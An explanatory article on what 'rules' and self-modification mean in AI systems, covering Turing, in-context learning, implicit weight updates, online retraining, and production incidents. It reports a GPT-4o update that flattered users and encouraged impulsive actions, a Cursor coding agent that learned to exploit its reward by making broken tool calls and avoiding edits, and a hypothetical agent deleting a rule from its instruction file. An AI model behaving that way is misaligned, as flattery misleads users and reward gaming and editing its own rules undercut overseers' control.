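# Do AI systems change their own rules while running, and what does "emergent" mean?

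## What counts as a rule in a machine-learning system?

A machine-learning system is a computer program whose behaviour depends partly on instructions people wrote and partly on numbers a training procedure worked out from data. Examples include chatbots, image generators, and AI agents that write software or book travel. Two common claims about these systems are too ambiguous to be true or false as stated, because "rule" and "emergent" each have several meanings. The first is that the systems rewrite their own rules as they run. The second is that their behaviour is "emergent" and therefore nobody can control it.

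In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested building a simple machine and teaching it as one teaches a child. He then asked how the machine's rules could change when it learns. A machine's rules of operation should describe completely how it will react, whatever happens to it, and if they do, they already cover every change it will ever undergo.

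Turing accepted the premise that the machine's complete rules of operation never change. He answered that learning changes rules "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity", and he invited the reader to compare the Constitution of the United States. He didn't explain the comparison, but the natural reading is that Congress can pass and repeal statutes without changing the procedure for doing so, which the Constitution lays down.

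An earlier part of the same paper makes the answer more exact. A digital computer moves in jumps from one definite state to the next, and its present state and input together determine the next state. In symbols, sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, xₜ), where s is the state, x is the input and F is the complete rule. F stays fixed while s changes constantly. But s includes everything in the machine's memory, which holds the instructions the machine is following as well as the numbers it is working on. People reasonably call those instructions rules. Learning rewrites part of s in a way that F already specifies. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a machine changes its rules and both be right, if one means F and the other means some part of s.

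A machine with a fixed F can still be hard to predict. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a number they hadn't tried.

### Where a rule can sit

Most current AI systems use a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights, and inference runs the network to produce an answer. The usual training method, gradient descent, works out whether raising each weight slightly would raise or lower the error, then moves that weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data.

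A language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. It produces long texts by adding each predicted token to the text so far and predicting again. Its context is all the text it can use when making a prediction, including hidden instructions from the developer and any notes the surrounding software has retrieved. An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The code, prompts, memory files and tools around the model make up its scaffold.

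The smallest complete example of most of this comes from the programmer Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt* (February 2026), who wrote a language model and its training procedure in 200 lines of Python. The program learns from about 32,000 first names and then generates plausible new ones, such as "karia". It is small enough for a reader to point at each of the places where something called a rule might sit:

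- The program code and architecture lay down which calculations happen and in what order. The same 200 lines govern the first step of training, the last step, and everything the model generates afterwards.
- The update rule says how the weights change in response to data. Karpathy notes that plain gradient descent would do, and uses a refinement called Adam, which also keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients. The program applies the rule 1,000 times. Over those steps the model's average error falls from about 3.3, the score for guessing at random among 27 symbols, to about 2.37.
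- The weights are 4,192 numbers. They start out random, the update rule moves them during training, and they stay fixed once the program begins to generate names. Large commercial models have hundreds of billions.
- The running state consists of intermediate results that the model keeps for the letters it has already produced, so that later letters can depend on earlier ones. The program empties this store before it starts each new name.
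- The scaffold's instructions and memory are missing from *microgpt*, which has no tools and no notes. In a commercial agent they include the developer's hidden instructions, saved facts about the user, and stored procedures for common tasks.

A change at one level often leaves the others unchanged. Karpathy explains that the first step in turning a model that only continues documents into a chat assistant is to replace the documents with curated conversations and continue training. This changes the weights but not the algorithm. The levels can also overlap. Some networks contain "fast weights", a matrix that a fixed update rule rewrites as each piece of input arrives, which could reasonably be counted as both weights and running state.

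For agents there is a more formal version. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of research on agents that update themselves from experience, write the state of an agent at step t as

Aₜ = (Θₜ, Mₜ, Tₜ, Wₜ).

Θ stands for the model's parameters, M for memory and context, T for tools and stored skills, and W for workflow, meaning the procedures that route a task from one step or agent to the next. M covers items that last for very different lengths of time, from a sentence in the current conversation to a note saved for next year. The program code that runs the network isn't listed separately.

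The formalism is useful because it breaks a change from Aₜ to Aₜ₊₁ into steps. The agent attempts a task and leaves a record of what it did, and a source of feedback scores the attempt. A proposal mechanism turns the record and the score into a set of candidate updates. A selection policy picks one of them, or no change at all, based on how useful each looks and whether it is authorised. An update operator then commits the choice. Chen and colleagues give the proposal mechanism and the update operator a parameter ψ with no time index, so in their notation these are the closest thing to Turing's unchanging rules. The selection policy has a time index because feedback can alter how the agent chooses its next update. An agent of this type can therefore change the criteria it uses to choose its own changes. This adds a layer to the situation described earlier but doesn't create a paradox.

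The level matters because the same words can have very different effects at different levels. Chen and colleagues give the example of the sentence "for this user, choose the fastest option even if it costs more". On a web page that an agent visits, it is an untrusted claim. In the agent's scratchpad it is temporary reasoning, and in long-term memory it is a preference that shapes later sessions. As a workflow policy it can affect many future tasks, and as a template for a tool's inputs it can lead the agent to spend money. Anyone asking whether the agent has "acquired a new rule" needs to know at which level the sentence appears.

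### Three senses of the word

Apart from the question of level, people use "rule" to mean three different things. A rule may be the computation a system performs, a regularity it has learned from data, or a norm it is supposed to obey, such as "never reveal a customer's address".

Turing's puzzle concerns rules in the sense of the computation. Regularities are rules in a looser sense. In the names that *microgpt* learns from, a "u" tends to follow a "q", and the trained model picks up this tendency, though no line of the program mentions either letter. In Karpathy's words, the model "doesn't learn explicit rules". It learns how probable each possible next letter is, and patterns like this one show up in those probabilities. The program draws each letter at random according to them, so it can also produce a "q" with no "u" after it. Nothing has changed when it does, because the regularity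 is only a tendency.

Norms cause the most confusion. Turing responded to a version of this confusion, the argument that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. He replied that this confused "rules of conduct" with "laws of behaviour". People can be conscious of rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, and can act on them. Laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", are laws of nature as they apply to a human body. A driver who goes through a red light breaks a rule of conduct without changing the traffic code or any law of behaviour.

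Likewise, an AI system that ignores an instruction breaks a norm without rewriting the norm or the computation that led to the breach. This is easy to miss because the word "instruction" has changed meaning since 1950. In the computers that Turing described, a unit called the control carried out the instructions in the right order, and its construction guaranteed that it would. Nothing guarantees that a chatbot will follow an instruction in its context. The developer's hidden instructions, the user's message and the model's reply are, as Karpathy puts it, all just tokens in a sequence. The weights determine how strongly a sentence like "do not delete any files" affects what comes next. Developers train models so that the effect is strong, but a model that deletes files anyway has performed the same computation as always.

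By contrast, an agent that opens the file containing the instruction and deletes the sentence has changed the text of the norm. Only this deletion fits the description that the AI "changed its rules", though people use it for both episodes.

### Four tests for a claimed change

Four questions clarify most claims that a system has changed its rules: which level changed, how long the change lasts, what carried it out, and who decided on it.

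The last two differ even in ordinary cases. Turing used a domestic example to explain how a computer can obey one instruction many times over. A mother wants her son Tommy to call at the cobbler's every morning to see whether her shoes are ready. She pins up a notice in the hall telling him to call there, and to destroy the notice once he comes home with the shoes. When Tommy tears it down, he removes a standing instruction, but his mother had decided on the removal before he left the house.

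A model with a single weight can illustrate the tests. It takes a number x and returns wx, with w = 2, but the user wants 3x. For x = 1, the model returns 2 instead of 3. There are at least three ways to fix this.

One is gradient descent. The operator supplies the example x = 1, y = 3 and measures the error as ½(wx − y)². The slope of that error with respect to w is (wx − y)x, so with a step size of 0.5 the update rule is

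w ← w − 0.5(wx − y)x.

At the start the slope is (2 − 3) × 1 = −1, and w moves from 2 to 2.5. On the next step the slope is −0.5, and w moves to 2.75. Each step halves the gap between w and 3, so after n steps w = 3 − (½)ⁿ. Anyone who knows the starting weight, the example and the update rule can calculate every later value of w before training begins. This example fits Turing's answer, because w has only an ephemeral validity while the rule that updates it stays the same throughout.

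Another way is to write a program that looks for example pairs in its context. If it finds a pair (a, b), it returns (b/a)x, and otherwise it returns wx. Given the pair (1, 3), it returns 3 for x = 1 and 12 for x = 4. When the pair is removed, it returns 2 and 8 again. Throughout, w stays at 2 and the code doesn't change. Large language models do something comparable, called in-context learning, when they pick up a new task from examples or instructions in the context with no change to their weights.

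The remaining way is to let the program edit its own source. Suppose its file contains the line "return w\*x" and a routine that runs whenever the output differs from what the user wanted. The routine tries a few replacement lines on the pair (1, 3) and saves one that gives the right answer, say "return w\*x + x". The weight is still 2, but the formula has changed, so the program now returns 3x for every x.

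| | Gradient steps | Pairs in the context | Editing the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which level changed? | The weights: w goes from 2 to 2.75 | The running state; w and the code stay the same | The program code; w stays at 2 |
| How long does it last? | Until someone trains the model again or restores the old weight | Until the pair leaves the context | Until another edit, or until someone restores the file |
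| What carried it out? | A training procedure outside the model | The program's ordinary computation | A routine inside the program |
| Who decided on it? | The operator, who chose the example and the step size | The user, who supplied the pair | The programmer, who wrote the trigger and the candidates; the routine picked among them |

The term self-modification is best kept for lasting changes to weights, instructions or code that a system's own actions bring about. Of these three programs, only the one that edits its source qualifies, and it's a weak example because a person decided in advance when it may edit and what it may try. It can still make a bad edit. The line "return w\*x + 1" also gives 3 when x = 1, but if the routine saves that line, the program returns 9 for x = 4, where the user wanted 12. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent's success on one task is evidence that an update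 was useful there, but doesn't justify a general rule.

Suppose somebody adds the norm "never return more than 10" to the context of the program that looks for pairs, and the program still returns 12 for x = 4. It has broken the norm, but the formula, the weight, the example pair and the wording of the norm are all unchanged. The answer to "which level changed?" is therefore "none", and the other three questions don't arise.

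The answers can also change while the arithmetic stays the same. Suppose the operator builds the gradient step into the finished product, so that it runs every time a user corrects the model's output. Each update still changes the same level by the same amount for the same length of time, but nobody starts the updates individually any more. The operator decided once to build them in, and users' corrections now trigger them. It would be misleading to say either that this model decides to rewrite itself or that its weights are fixed.

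Of the four questions, "who decided?" most often lacks a clear answer. In a February 1947 lecture on a planned machine, the Automatic Computing Engine, Turing described "constructing an instruction and then obeying it" as an ordinary programming technique. In that case, the programmer clearly decided everything. Later in the lecture he imagined a machine whose instruction tables could modify themselves if good reason arose. After it had run for some time, its instructions might have "altered out of all recognition" while it still did worthwhile calculations, perhaps the ones its builders had wanted, but far more efficiently. Its builders would have decided that it could change, but he thought they would have to admit that they had not foreseen how it would change.

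## Does a chatbot change while you talk to it?

An ordinary chatbot's weights stay the same while it answers, but its running state changes with every word the user or the model adds. This is enough for the chatbot to pick up names, instructions and even new tasks during a conversation.

### One message, step by step

Nearly all chatbots use a transformer, a type of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens. Suppose a user types "What is the capital of Peru?" The surrounding software places this message after the developer's hidden instructions and the earlier conversation, then splits the whole text into tokens. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), uses 12,288 numbers per token.

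The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3. Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between tokens. Weight matrices turn each token's vector into three new vectors, called the query, key and value. The layer compares a token's query with the key of every token up to and including that token, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products to get a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The output is an average of the values, weighted by those shares. This lets the vector at the question mark take in information from "capital" and "Peru". A feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix.

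After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random. For Anthropic's Claude models, the software draws only from the most likely tokens, keeping enough of them for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.99, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025). The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats for the next one.

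Each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so the software can store the keys and values of earlier tokens instead of recalculating them. This store, called the KV cache, is a much larger version of the one Karpathy's *microgpt* keeps for its letters. It grows by one entry per token in every layer. Each step uses the model's weights without changing them.

The cache is usually deleted soon after the conversation ends. Anthropic clears a stored prompt after a period of inactivity, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic, April 2026). If the user then comes back, the software runs the text through the model again, and the same weights produce the same keys and values, apart from rounding. The transcript remains on the company's servers as ordinary text. The company may later train a model on it, but no training happens during the conversation.

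A bug that Anthropic describes in the same post shows how much depends on this re-sent text. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history. In March 2026, Anthropic tried to save users money by deleting old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. By mistake, the software deleted it again on every later turn. Claude kept working with its weights unaffected, but it became forgetful and repetitive because the text it received no longer included the reasons for its earlier edits.

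### How fixed weights can pick up a new task

Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few worked examples of a task, followed by a new case, and let it continue the text. They did not update any of its 175 billion weights. The context window, the maximum length of the context, was 2,048 tokens, usually enough for 10 to 100 examples. With the same weights, GPT-3's accuracy on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, rose from 64.3% with only an instruction to 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several.

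The researchers also tested GPT-3 on invented words. After giving it a few examples of other made-up words in use, they told it that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, and asked for a sentence using the word. Its sentence began "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". This is slightly awkward English, but GPT-3 had used the new verb in the past tense.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task from scratch at inference or recognises a pattern from its training. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) recounts the later dispute. One group replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones and found that performance hardly dropped, which suggests that examples mostly help the model find a task it already knows. Another group found that larger models do start to learn from switched labels. Probably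 both happen, to degrees that depend on the model and the task. The weights stay fixed in either case, so the answer doesn't affect whether the system has rewritten itself.

The best-understood mechanism is the induction head. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that together continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, the pair makes B more likely after the next A.

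Suppose a conversation mentions "Dr Varga" once, and some paragraphs later the text reaches "Dr" again. In an earlier layer, one head has copied information about each token into the vector of the token after it, so the vector for "Varga" contains information about "Dr". In a later layer, the induction head compares the query of the new "Dr" with the keys of earlier tokens. The copied information makes "Varga" a good match, and the head raises the probability that "Varga" comes next. One layer isn't enough because "Varga" and the second "Dr" have no information in common at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains.

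The same procedure, stored in the weights, works for any names A and B that the conversation supplies, including pairs that never occurred in the training data.

Olsson and colleagues tested how much in-context learning induction heads explain by analysing 34 transformers and switching off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models, in-context learning fell sharply without the induction heads, which is causal evidence. In large models, the evidence was mostly correlational. The heads form early in training, at the same point where in-context learning suddenly improves. More recently, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reported a test on somewhat larger models, using made-up token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did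 much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

Induction heads are clearly one of the mechanisms behind in-context learning, but they may not be the only one. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares them with another candidate, "function vector" heads, whose outputs compactly encode a whole task.

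### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

The procedure in the weights can even be a learning algorithm. The simplest case uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and multiplies each value directly by its score.

Take a context with two example pairs, (1, 3) and (2, 6), and the question of what goes with x = 4. One way to answer is to train a weight w by gradient descent, starting from w = 0. For half the total squared error, a single step with step size η gives

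w₁ = η Σ yᵢxᵢ.

With η = 0.2 this is 0.2 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 3, and the prediction is 3 × 4 = 12.

A linear attention layer can get the same answer without w. Let each xᵢ be a key, each yᵢ a value, and the new x the query. The layer multiplies each value by the match between key and query, adds up the results, and scales by η:

0.2 × [3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4)] = 0.2 × (12 + 48) = 12.

This is the same sum with the brackets moved. The number w₁ = 3 appears in the first calculation and nowhere in the second. (The step size happens to suit these two pairs. With only the first pair, both routes give 2.4 instead of 12, since one step of gradient descent is often not enough.)

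In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on many small regression problems and found that it performed identically to one step of gradient descent, even on inputs unlike those in its training. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for this kind of layer and data, a layer that carries out one such step has the lowest possible training error.

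These results, from linear attention and toy regression, show that a network with fixed weights can run a learning procedure on its context, and that ordinary training can produce such a network. It's much less clear how far this applies to a commercial chatbot, which is trained on an enormous range of text and typically uses softmax attention.

### The implicit weight update

Dherin and colleagues removed the restriction to linear attention and found an exact formula for the change to the weights that would have the same effect as the context. This formula is probably the best technical support for the claim that chatbots rewrite themselves as they run.

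Consider one attention layer followed by a feedforward network whose first weight matrix is W. Let x be the current token, A(x) the attention output when x stands alone, and A(C, x) the output when the context C comes before it. The difference that the context makes is

δA = A(C, x) − A(x).

With the context present, the first step of the feedforward network computes

W A(C, x) = W A(x) + W δA.

Now remove the context and add some matrix ΔW to the weights instead. The same step computes

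(W + ΔW) A(x) = W A(x) + ΔW A(x).

The two results agree if ΔW A(x) = W δA. To find a matrix that satisfies this, try a column vector u multiplied by the row vector A(x)ᵀ. Since A(x)ᵀA(x) equals ‖A(x)‖², the sum of the squared entries of A(x), the condition becomes u‖A(x)‖² = W δA. Solving for u gives

ΔW = (W δA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖².

This works whenever A(x) isn't zero. Everything later in the block receives the same numbers as before, so the block's output is the same too.

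For a small example, let W = [[1, 2], [0, 1]], A(x) = (1, 0) and δA = (0, 1).

- With the context, the attention output is (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), and W turns it into (1 + 2, 0 + 1) = (3, 1).
- For the other route, W δA = (2, 1) and ‖A(x)‖² = 1, so ΔW = [[2, 0], [1, 0]]. The new matrix W + ΔW is [[3, 2], [1, 1]], and it turns (1, 0) into (3, 1).

The match is exact, but matrices other than ΔW achieve it too. Multiplying by (1, 0) picks out the first column, so the second column of ΔW could hold any numbers. Dherin and colleagues prove that their formula gives the smallest solution, measured by the sum of the squared entries.

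### Does the model edit itself?

Their abstract describes a transformer block that can "implicitly modify the weights" of its feedforward network. The paper states that this weight update belongs to a different computation, "never performed on the hardware", that would have produced the same output, so it does not show that chatbots retrain themselves on every prompt.

The model in the example never stored the matrix [[3, 2], [1, 1]]. Computing it wouldn't help either, because the formula for ΔW contains δA, and finding δA requires the attention output with the context. Once the model has that output, it already has what it needs to answer in the usual way.

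The update also changes with the token. Suppose another token x′ has A(x′) = (0, 1), and the context adds the same δA = (0, 1). With the context, the layer now computes W(0, 2) = (4, 2). If the model had really edited its weights while processing x, the edited matrix [[3, 2], [1, 1]] should also turn A(x′) into (4, 2). It gives (2, 1), which is what the original W gives without context. To match (4, 2), the formula needs a new update, [[0, 2], [0, 1]]. A long reply would need a new set of hypothetical weights for every token. People who say that a system changed its own rules usually mean that it now has a new rule, which it will apply to the next case.

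The formula holds for any weights, trained or not. I think this is the most telling point, and anyone who read only the abstract would miss it.

Even a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and outputs gibberish, has an exact ΔW for every prompt. So the existence of ΔW isn't evidence that a model has learned anything, let alone edited itself. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive updates as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that any sequence of additions to a matrix can be written that way with a suitably chosen error measure.

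Likewise, when the toy program that looks for example pairs is given the pair (1, 3), it behaves just like a program with w = 3, though its own w is still 2.

Dherin and colleagues tested whether the formula helps explain learning in experiments that all used transformers trained to solve linear regression problems from examples in the context. In a 10-layer model, the ordinary calculation and the one with substitute weights agreed to about one part in a million. This confirms the algebra, which in a realistic block also requires changing a bias, a constant that the network adds.

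To compare the implicit updates with real training, researchers fine-tuned the feedforward weights of one copy of a model on the same examples that another copy received in its context. The error fell similarly in both, and the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as the fine-tuning steps. When the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design, the implicit updates still existed but fluctuated without settling. So whether the updates amount to useful learning depends on the architecture and its training, which the formula doesn't cover.

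The researchers also looked for a single fixed weight update that could replace the context for every query. In a one-layer model, they fitted the update to as many as 100 sample queries and tested it on 100 others. The more queries they used for the fit, the closer the update came to the effect of the real context. An engineer who saved this "thought patch" into a model would actually change its weights, but the model would not be changing them itself.

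In *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (December 2025), Innocenti and Achour extended the formula to every token position, later blocks, and the normalisation steps of standard transformers. They tested it on a five-layer model, again with linear regression, and considered the production of only one token. They suggest analysing models trained on language next.

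The equivalence does support the more modest claim that, within a block, any effect a context has on the output could also have come from different weights. This matters for safety because a developer who has tested a model on some prompts can't assume it will behave the same way after a very different prompt just because its weights are fixed. Olsson and colleagues similarly worried that in-context learning makes it harder to anticipate what a model will do after a long context.

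### What in-context learning can't do

The most obvious limit of in-context learning is that it doesn't last. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, describes it as suffering from "long-term memory loss". A result from one call to the model can affect the next only if something puts it back into the prompt.

The context window sets another limit. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a mathematical account of when context or fine-tuning works better. Once the examples fill the window, adding more doesn't increase the gain from context. Fine-tuning is limited by how much information the weight update can store. If that limit is too low, fine-tuning never works as well as context, however much data it gets. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which performance levelled off or got worse as the context grew longer, even within the window.

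*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning with learning from the same examples in the context. The researchers tested 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on artificial languages. They generated strings of symbols from a hidden grammar, so no model could have seen the strings before. A model passed if it gave grammatical strings a higher probability than similar strings with errors. Fine-tuning generally did better on new strings from the same language, but the two methods did equally well on related languages that the models hadn't practised. In-context learning was also more fragile. Its results varied a lot between models and depended on which symbols the language used, even when the grammar was the same.

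A model can also pick up a pattern from the context and then fail to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, arranged unrelated words in a grid, moved at random between neighbouring cells, and gave the model only the resulting list of words. In four open models, the internal vectors for words that were neighbours in the grid gradually became more alike, so the network represented the grid's layout.

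The models reliably named a valid neighbour when they had to continue the list immediately, but they struggled when the list was in the user's message and the answer came a few tokens later, in the model's own turn. They also did badly when they had to work out a rule such as "two cells down" from examples and apply it to a new word, scoring about 40% on the smaller grid. Some scored above 75% once the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle.

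Lepori and colleagues then tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Both did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Much stronger models have come out since these two were released in 2025, so this failure may be gone. The distinction between encoding a pattern and being able to use it will probably stay useful.

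### Why the answers still change from day to day

People who use a chatbot regularly often feel that it has changed, and they can be right even when its weights haven't. The most common reason is sampling. The software draws each token at random, and one different word early in a reply can change the rest of it.

Turning off the randomness doesn't quite solve this. An operator can set the temperature, which controls how random the draw is, to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which an open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 distinct replies. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New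 York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. The difference is usually far too small to matter, but it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds in a separate test for a job that normally took 26.

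Operators also change the software and instructions around the model. In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes: the bug that deleted old reasoning, a lower default for how much the model reasons before it answers, and a new hidden instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. One of the company's evaluations showed a 3% drop in performance from a prompt change of this kind, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. Developers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface weren't affected, which is good evidence that the weights weren't the cause.

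Memory features work through the context as well. The software saves a note, such as "the user is vegetarian", and inserts it into later conversations. A request for dinner ideas may then get a different answer from the one it got last month, and deleting the note removes its influence. (Agents that write and edit their own memory files raise further questions.)

Sometimes a chatbot's answers change because the system running it has a fault. In August and September 2025, three faults degraded Claude's answers. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users were affected much more than others. Another fault occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so a few people who asked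 questions in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips, and could exclude the most likely token. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic had trouble telling the early complaints apart from the normal variation in user feedback, so an ordinary user is unlikely to identify the cause from a few odd replies.

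Finally, the company may replace the model. Claude Opus 4.7, which became available in Claude Code in April 2026, tends to write longer responses than Opus 4.6. Someone who knows the product only as "Claude" might see this as a change of habit. In this case the weights are different, because Anthropic trained a new version and put it into the product.

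## Which systems update their weights while in use?

Some recommendation feeds and coding assistants get new weights every few minutes or hours, because their operators keep retraining them on what users do. Some language models also change a matrix inside the network as they process text, but a built-in rule determines those changes, just as operators control the retraining.

### Retraining on what users do

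An operator who retrains on live data usually keeps two copies of the model, one that serves users and one that is being trained. Software records how users respond to the first copy and turns their responses into training examples or rewards. A training procedure adjusts the weights of the second copy, and the operator sends the new weights to the servers. Users' responses to the updated model supply the data for the next round.

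Recommendation systems were updating their weights while in use before chatbots were common. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes one built at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Liu and colleagues argue that language patterns barely change over centuries, while a user's interests can shift within a minute, so a recommender trained on last week's clicks is already out of date.

Monolith creates training examples by pairing each click or purchase with the data recorded when the system showed the item, sometimes days earlier. The model has a separate vector for every user and item, plus a network that they all share. Only a small fraction of the vectors change in any minute, so the system sends just those to the live servers, about 400 megabytes if 100,000 of them have changed. The shared network changes more slowly and is sent once a day, when traffic is low. These updates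 are scheduled and happen far too often for a person to review each one.

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit with AUC, a score for how reliably a model ranks items that users click above items they don't. In a simulation on a week of advertising data, a model without online updates scored about 79.4. Updating every five hours raised this to 79.66, and updating every half hour raised it to 79.80. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, the improvement was much larger, 14% to 18% on each of seven days.

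The code editor Cursor applied the same idea to language models. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and in September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor trained the model with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely.

Suppose the model should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

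0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p is above 25%. (The reward that Cursor actually used was more complicated.) This training method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, so Cursor had to release new weights and collect fresh data after every update. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

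In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they could release a new version as often as every five hours. They run a set of evaluations on each candidate and deploy it if they find no significant regressions. They do not mention anyone having to approve each version. In a comparative test with real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

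The same loop can reinforce unwanted behaviour. Cursor at first threw away examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, such as with a malformed command to read a file. Composer therefore never received a negative reward for a broken call on a hard task, and it learned to make such calls. At another point it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

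### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI updated its main chatbot less often, releasing five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in about a year, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, the company retrained the model, evaluated it, had experienced testers talk to it, and tried it on a small number of users before deciding whether to launch it.

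One of these updates, in April 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

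The evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy and decided to launch.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions, which reduced the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

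OpenAI's staff chose the rewards, trained the new weights, overrode the testers' doubts and released the result, so the chatbot did not become a flatterer by talking to people. Staff could reverse the change because they still had the old weights. The company has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the measurements look good.

### Why most large models stay frozen

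New training can damage what a model already does well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model with two weights returns w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and earlier training has set both weights to 1, so that it correctly returns 2 for the input (1, 1). The operator now wants it to return 3 for the input (1, 0). One gradient step of size 1 on this example alone moves the weights from (1, 1) to (3, 1). The model now correctly returns 3 for (1, 0), but it returns 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

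The weights (3, −1) would have given correct answers for both the old and the new example, but training on the new one did nothing to preserve the old answer. Mixing old examples into the new training data helps, though an operator can't include examples of everything a large model has learned. *Latent Context Compilation* (2026) notes that storing a particular text in a model's weights often damages its general ability to follow instructions.

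Forgetting matters less for a recommender, because last month's interests are often of little use. A chatbot has to learn today's news without losing its ability to do arithmetic, speak French or refuse harmful requests. It also needs new tests after each update, and the GPT-4o case shows that even an elaborate review can miss a serious change. Freezing the weights ensures that people use the version the company tested.

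Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in 2025 that most other providers released new language models only every few months. Chen and colleagues observed in October 2026 that the parameters of deployed language models typically stay fixed.

### A matrix that changes with every token

Some language models with frozen weights contain a matrix that changes as they process text. Its purpose is mainly to limit computation. A KV cache grows with the text, so each new token takes more computation than the last, whereas a fixed-size matrix keeps the computation per token constant.

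The linear attention layer described earlier can compute its output from such a matrix, S. For each token with key k and value v, it adds vkᵀ to S, and at the end it multiplies S by the query. Unlike the implicit weight update in ordinary in-context learning, this update actually happens in the computer's memory.

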